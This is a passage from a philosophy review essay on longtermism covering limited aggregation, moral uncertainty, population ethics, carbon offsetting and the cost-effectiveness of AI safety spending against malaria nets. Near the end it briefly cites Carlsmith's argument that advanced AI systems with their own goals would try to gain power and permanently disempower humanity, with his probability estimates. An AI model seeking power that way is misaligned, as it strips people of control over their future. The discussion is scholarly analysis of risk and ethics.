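| One shared risk | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | A million, each discounted to 1/100,000 |

AI catastrophe belongs in the second row. Arthur can't justify abandoning the patients by telling them that 50 other people would have died, because he is almost certain that nobody would have. Curran concludes that adding up such heavily discounted complaints fails to respect the patients.

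Longtermists might object that some risks to humanity are large, unlike the one in the example. But Curran's argument depends on how much an intervention reduces the risk, and we have little control over the distant future. The argument doesn't apply to actions that would affect the future with high probability, such as leaving money in trust. Curran assumes that future people have the same claims as anyone else, so the argument doesn't depend on doubts about their moral status.

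The conclusion applies well beyond longtermism, and Curran grants that it would very plausibly rule out many current precautions against natural disasters. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the premises. Curran is torn too, and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently allow such precautions while forbidding us to let a man die so that a trainload of passengers can arrive on time.

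PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists Curran's work among its key readings on longtermism, as the reading on limited aggregation. Curran cites no chapters from *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, but does cite two from its sister series on political philosophy and a journal article by Lazar on limited aggregation and risk. So although the paper addresses questions related to those in Fischer's chapter, it doesn't draw on that chapter.

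### The contractualist case for malaria nets

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good, applied the argument to donors' choices. Its paper *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that contractualists should fund the Against Malaria Foundation before work on existential risk. The organisation asks what a donor could say to a desperately poor person whose child may die because the money went elsewhere. The argument is conditional, so a reader who rejects contractualism can accept it without changing where they donate.

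Its strength depends on which kind of complaint we use. If a bed net lowers an especially vulnerable child's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, that is 300 times the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to $1 billion of AI safety spending, so the child has the stronger ex ante claim. But the child's claim is more than 300 times weaker than that of a patient who will certainly die without treatment. An ex ante contractualist should apparently fund the patient, even if the same money would buy enough nets to save many children.

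The ex post view gives firmer support for donating nets. A million such nets would save about 3,000 children, and because the children's risks are largely independent, the donor can be practically certain of saving some.

Francis offers longtermists a way to resist both arguments without accepting that headaches can outweigh deaths. In the central example, we can save either a hundred Texans from certain death or eight million New Yorkers from a 1-in-10,000 chance of all dying in a disaster. On the usual ex ante and ex post views, we should save the Texans. Francis argues that we should protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation, because a claim against a small risk of death is relevant to a claim against certain death. The low probability makes each New Yorker's claim weaker, but the claim still counts towards the total.

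Curran anticipates a reply based on a new flight path that would save many passengers time but impose a tiny risk of death on an island's only inhabitant. If we decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant when weighed against a death, so we could never open the route.

One repair would be to compare the full harm behind the weaker claim with the discounted strength of the stronger one. The New Yorkers' deaths would then count against the Texans', and the passengers' convenience would count against the islander's tiny risk. But this repair runs into trouble if a million people live under the flight path and ten of them will almost certainly die. Each of the million would have only a tiny discounted claim, so enough convenience could outweigh ten deaths, which is the kind of result limited aggregation was meant to prevent.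 Still, Francis's verdict in the central example is the more plausible one, because a government that refused to prepare for a pandemic on the grounds that it would probably never come would be making a serious mistake.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

Someone unsure whether to believe the contractualists or the consequentialists faces moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral principles are true rather than about what will happen. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (volume 7), Sepielli argues that, in one sense, the right act depends on how probable the various moral theories are. People need norms to guide them when they are unsure what is right, and a norm that ignores their uncertainty can't do that.

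The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objects that this has unacceptable implications for what is right and whom we can blame. If probability means personal confidence, a man who is certain of a vile moral view might act rightly, in this sense, by following it. In reply, Sepielli instead uses epistemic probabilities, which depend on what the evidence supports. The man's certainty then doesn't excuse him, because his evidence doesn't justify it.

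MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord thank Sepielli, along with Wedgwood and Voorhoeve, in the acknowledgements to their book *Moral Uncertainty*. MacAskill and Ord are leading longtermists, so this is a personal connection between the two groups, but it doesn't show that the book relies on the chapter.

Chelsea Rosenthal draws a practical conclusion from moral uncertainty in Timmons's *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics Volume 8* (2018). Her title is "Why Desperate Times (But Only Desperate Times) Call for Consequentialism". A simple calculation shows how uncertainty could lead there. Suppose you are 80% confident in a deontological view that forbids killing an innocent person whatever the benefits, and 20% confident in consequentialism. Suppose also that the wrong of killing, on the first view, counts as much as the loss of 1,000 lives on the second. Killing one person to save n others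 then has these expected costs and benefits:

- cost: 0.8 × 1,000 = 800
- benefit: 0.2 × (n − 1)

The benefit is greater only when killing one person saves more than 4,001 others. You would therefore refuse to kill one person to save five but would do it to save a million, even though neither theory contains a threshold. The exact number means little, because there is no agreed way to put the two theories on one scale.

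Whether this reasoning covers a small chance of extinction depends on how we treat probability and future people. With about eight billion people alive, the 1-in-100,000 reduction in extinction risk that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, well over the threshold. A $10,000 donation would save only 0.8, far below it. But if we add the 10¹⁴ future lives in their restricted estimate, the same donation would save 10,000 lives in expectation and pass the threshold.

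On that arithmetic, it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to obtain $10,000 for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this implication because they claim a duty only where the best option breaks no serious moral prohibition. Treating the wrong of killing as a million times worse raises the threshold to about four billion lives, which rules out the killing on the restricted estimate. The killing would still be permissible on their main estimate of 10²⁴, where $10,000 saves 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. If the far future counts in full, almost any time is desperate, so the "only" in Rosenthal's title excludes almost nothing.

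She could reserve "desperate" for emergencies in which disaster is likely. This fits the ordinary meaning of the word and would exclude most spending on existential risk. But she would also have to defend it against Lazar's argument that we shouldn't ignore a possibility just because its probability is below some threshold.

Michael Bukoski proposes a contractualist alternative in volume 13. A contractualist might ask which principles for handling moral uncertainty any individual could reasonably reject, instead of adding up values across theories. Someone who would be killed to reduce extinction risk by one in ten billion could surely reject a principle that permits the killing. But contractualism is one of the theories we are uncertain about, and a consequentialist will ask why it should also set the rules for deciding between them.

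## What we owe to people who may or may not exist

Some future people will be born whatever we do, and we can think about what we owe them much as we do for strangers in another country. It is harder to work out what we owe people whose existence depends on our choices, including everyone who will live only if humanity avoids extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether an extra happy life makes the world better at all.

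On the total view, it does. Thornley (2022) explains the calculation in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Each person is given a number for how good their life is, positive for good lives and negative for bad ones, and the population with the higher total is better. This explains why extinction would be so much worse than a disaster that humanity survived. Rendall regards the value of additional good lives as our strongest reason to keep life on Earth going.

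The total view also seems to imply that for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel compares ten billion flourishing people with a much larger number of simple creatures, such as oysters, whose short lives contain only mild pleasures. With enough oysters, their total welfare is higher, so the total view seems to favour them. According to *Population ethics and conflict-of-value imprecision*, the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for every theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only for utilitarianism.

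On a person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway. People who hold this view point out that a child who is never conceived misses nothing and has no complaint. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Most who agree with him add that it would be wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable. It is hard to explain why misery counts against creating a life if happiness doesn't count in favour. One explanation is that the miserable child could complain, whereas the happy child who never exists could not. Thornley's doctoral thesis, *Papers in population ethics* (2024), draws out counterintuitive implications of two theories based on complaints.

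Suppose we can cut by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive and prevent a trillion later lives. On the total view, this saves about 10 billion lives in expectation, nearly all of them future ones. On a person-affecting view, it saves 80 million, which is less than a hundredth as many but still more than the number of people who die worldwide in a year.

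### Whether anything is good without being good for someone

In *What Is Goodness Good For?* (volume 4), Piller (2014) defends an idea behind many person-affecting views. He argues that being good for someone is the basic notion, and that moral theory shouldn't start from things that are simply good. On this view, pain is bad in the sense that A's pain is bad for A, B's pain is bad for B, and so on.

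The dispute affects whether we should add up different people's happiness. John Stuart Mill and Taurek agree that a person's happiness is important. But Mill thought that A's happiness is both good for A and a good thing, and if it is a good thing, more of it must be better. Piller thinks this treats people as valuable objects. If human life were simply a good thing, more lives would be better than fewer, which conflicts with the common conviction that we must not destroy lives but needn't create them. A defender of the total view will reply that this conviction is what is in dispute, and Piller relies on it without arguing for it.

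Piller does answer the objection that we need simple goodness to compare one person's loss with another's. Losing an arm is worse for anyone than losing an umbrella, so someone impartial can conclude that it is better for A to lose an umbrella than for B to lose an arm, without adding anything up. Piller also accepts that an outcome is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. If preventing the catastrophe cost nothing, it would pass this test, since it would be better for all 8 billion people. But if the money could have saved malaria victims instead, some people are worse off, and the test no longer shows which outcome is better.

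Piller's chapter supplies a premise for population ethics rather than a theory of it. In a footnote, he says he has not discussed the non-identity problem, which arises because choices that affect the distant future also affect who meets whom, and so who is born. If a permanent AI-backed tyranny arose three centuries from now, its subjects would never have existed had history gone differently, so if their lives are worth living, the tyranny isn't worse for any of them. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives us no reason to prevent it for their sake, though Greaves and MacAskill expect that on nearly every view, better lives under AI rule would be a benefit.

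In the same footnote, Piller describes our concern for future generations as a concern for the people who will exist, whoever they are, and cites Caspar Hare for an answer of this kind. Such a concern would give us a reason to prevent the tyranny. His comparison of the arm and the umbrella suggests how to defend this answer, because a life of oppression is worse for anyone than a free one. But this concern gives us no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of later people, because after extinction there would be nobody to be concerned about.

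Piller's example of a moral theory built from what is good for people is Scanlon's contractualism, which the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has applied to extinction. She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent happy lives, end civilisation and intelligent life, bring pain and early death to people alive at the time, and cause them psychological suffering. She thinks only the last two could make it wrong, because only they give any individual grounds to reject a principle allowing it. They are enough to condemn an AI developer who gets everyone killed. But if everyone freely decided to have no children, and nobody minded that humanity would end, it seems nobody would be wronged. On the total view, that peaceful ending would be almost as bad as the catastrophe in the example, since it would prevent the same trillion lives.

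### Limits on how far small goods add up

Anyone who adds up well-being also needs to know what it consists of. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, raises a problem for pluralists, who think that knowledge, friendship and other things are good for us in themselves alongside pleasure. Imagine a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but with as much knowledge and friendship as you like. It seems plausible that there is a limit to how good such a life could be. Pummer argues that pluralists have three options, none of them attractive:

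- They can deny the limit. A life of unrelieved pain could then be better than any ordinary happy life, given enough knowledge and friendship.
- They can apply the limit only to lives with at least a certain amount of pain. Two lives could then be identical except for one extra drop of pain, yet differ enormously in how good they are, because only one of them is subject to the limit.
- They can cap the contribution that goods other than pleasure make to any life.

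Pummer illustrates the cap with four painless lives that contain equal pleasure.

| Life | Units of other goods | Contribution to well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 5 | 300 |
| P | 200 | 999 |
| W | 500 | 999.99 |
| V | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

The 195 extra units in P add 699 to well-being, while the nearly 20 million extra units in V add less than 0.01. It is odd that the larger increase should matter so little if the smaller one matters so much. Saying that the pain threshold is vague may not help. On what is arguably the standard theory of vagueness, there is still a pair of lives with one on each side of the threshold, even if no fact settles which pair it is.

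Pummer concludes that these difficulties may push us back towards hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. This would matter to longtermists who include digital minds in their estimates, because on a hedonist view digital minds that felt nothing would add nothing to the total, however many there were and however much they understood.

Pummer writes about well-being within a single life, so the chapter supplies a premise for population ethics without directly addressing it. But the same problem arises for populations. As Rendall explains, some philosophers try to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by holding that no number of mediocre lives can outweigh a good one. They need a level at which a life becomes good, and a tiny difference in well-being around that level would make an unlimited difference to the value of a large population. If they instead cap the value of extra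 lives, the trillion lives in the example might count for hardly more than a billion.

Pummer comes closest to population ethics in discussing very long lives of mild pleasure. A hedonist who adds up pleasure over time must accept that such a life, if long enough, is better than a thousand years of ecstasy, which is the Repugnant Conclusion within one life. Pummer thinks hedonists can defensibly accept this, because it is even harder to believe that duration doesn't matter. If only intensity counted, one second of pleasure at intensity 1,000 would be better than 10,000 years at 999.99999.

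Pummer cites an unpublished paper by Nick Beckstead, a philosopher known for work on the importance of the far future, and thanks Beckstead, Greaves, Ord and Parfit for comments. Longtermists therefore helped with the chapter, but that doesn't mean they use it in their own arguments.

### Incomplete rankings and benefits that come later

Pummer writes as if every life had an exact score, but perhaps some lives can't be fully ranked, like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album in Hare's example. Philosophers who follow Ruth Chang say that such options are on a par. Timmons lists the topic of Jamie Dreier's chapter in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics Volume 12*, "Blessed Lives, Bright Prospects, Incomplete Orderings", as explaining value comparisons in cases of parity. Such an explanation, too, is a premise for population ethics rather than a position in it.

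One alternative to the total view is parity, on which adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, but the two worlds are not equally good either. This has an awkward result when the numbers are large. Suppose the value of adding a life can reasonably be put anywhere between plus and minus a hundredth of the value of saving one. For a trillion added lives, the range runs from plus 10 billion to minus 10 billion. The 8 billion deaths in the example fall inside that range, so we could no longer say that avoiding the catastrophe was better, even though the catastrophe would kill everyone alive. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". A person-affecting view that ignores the extra lives does better here, because it at least counts the 80 million. In one chapter of *Papers in population ethics*, Thornley concludes that objections to related views give us reason to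 embrace the total view.

"Prudence, Beneficence, and Time" by Ben Bradley, which Timmons includes in volume 14, has sections on time-neutral and time-relative prudence and on the connection between prudence (concern for one's own good) and beneficence (concern for the good of others). If it is reasonable to care less about your own pain because it is thirty years away, and beneficence works in the same way, then it may be reasonable to care less about the distant pain of strangers. This would weaken the longtermist premise that future people's interests count as much as ours, but only to a limited extent, because prudence covers one lifetime and can't settle how to discount over a thousand years. Bradley (2024) lists a separate paper on population ethics, written for the journal *Analysis*, about the asymmetry between creating happy and miserable people.

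### Offsetting harm to future people

We may owe future people something even if we have no duty to create them, since we can harm those who come to exist. In *Offsetting Harm* (volume 12), Deigan (2021) asks how someone can permissibly emit carbon dioxide and then pay to remove the same amount.

Deigan begins with a machine that will soon give an innocent person a mildly painful shock. The more weight there is on the machine's scale, the worse the shock. A bystander puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one off. This seems permissible. MacAskill and Broome would say this is because offsetting prevents your action from doing harm. Deigan replies that the red weight is still on the scale and still makes the shock worse, just as the carbon dioxide molecules you emit keep warming the planet after you pay to remove others.

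He therefore proposes replacing the usual rule against doing harm with a rule against making a net contribution to any harm. The bystander's net contribution is zero. But suppose the bystander stops the shock and then gives the victim an equally painful one. The victim is no worse off overall, yet this is wrong, because the bystander has contributed all of the second harm. The bystander also may not make the shock longer but less intense without the victim's consent.

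This is difficult to apply to the climate because, as Deigan notes, it depends on which harms occur and when. If you emit a tonne of carbon today and remove a tonne in 2060, you may have made a heatwave in 2050 worse, and the removal can't undo that. Tank's *Offsetting and Past Emissions* argues that because our past emissions continue to do harm, justice requires us to bring our lifetime total to zero. Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* points out that offsetting does little good for the money. Offsetting a lifetime's emissions adds at most seven years of life in total, while giving the same sum to a malaria charity saves at least one child in expectation. A longtermist could make a similar comparison with AI safety, but a deontologist will reply that doing good elsewhere doesn't cancel a harm.

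Climate ethicists have made some direct use of the chapter. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) cites Deigan among those who endorse some form of Broome's argument that people who offset do no harm. The citation is loose, since Deigan agrees that offsetting can be permissible but denies that it does no harm.

The rule also bears on AI companies that fund safety research to make up for the risks they create. Deigan's account requires a harm that is already threatened regardless of what the agent does. If a rival's system already threatens a catastrophe, a company that makes that system slightly more dangerous might offset the added danger by also making the system safer. But if the company's own system causes a different catastrophe, the company is like the bystander who stops one shock and delivers another.

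### The case for reducing AI risk without future people

Whether a person-affecting view still favours work on AI depends on how much that work costs. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life, saving 80 million people with bednets would cost $320 billion, assuming nets could save that many. Someone who ignores the trillion later lives should therefore prefer the one-point reduction in risk if it costs less than that. On the total view, the same reduction would be worth up to about $40 trillion.

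Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate for AI safety is less favourable. They assume $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which saves 80,000 present lives at $12,500 each. On those figures, bednets are about three times as cost-effective at saving present lives, so the case for AI safety depends on counting the benefits to future people.

The result is very sensitive to the size of the risk. In *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), a collection by supporters and critics of the view, Joe Carlsmith examines the argument that advanced AI systems with goals of their own would try to gain power and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith had earlier put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10%. If the risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the money saves 8 million present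 lives at $125 each. AI safety is then 32 times as cost-effective as bednets, counting only people alive today.

That factor is probably too high. People who lose power don't necessarily lose their lives, and bednets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. The estimate also relies on adding up tiny chances of rescue across billions of people, which Curran thinks we shouldn't do when others face near-certain death. Still, if Carlsmith's estimate is even roughly right, only large corrections would reverse the result.

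Governments can justify spending on risk reduction more easily than donors can. In the same book, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, because citizens are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death. US agencies typically value preventing one death at over $10 million. The one-in-100,000 reduction would save about 3,400 of 340 million Americans in expectation, which is worth $34 billion at that value. A $1 billion programme that achieved this would be a bargain for the US government even if it counted only its own citizens, though the same programme looks worse than bednets to a donor.

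Shulman and Thornley think governments should adopt this approach partly because the longtermist argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments can't impose. The case for some projects would still depend on future people. A refuge where a few thousand people could survive the catastrophe and rebuild would save almost none of the 8 billion, but on the total view it could save most of the trillion future lives.
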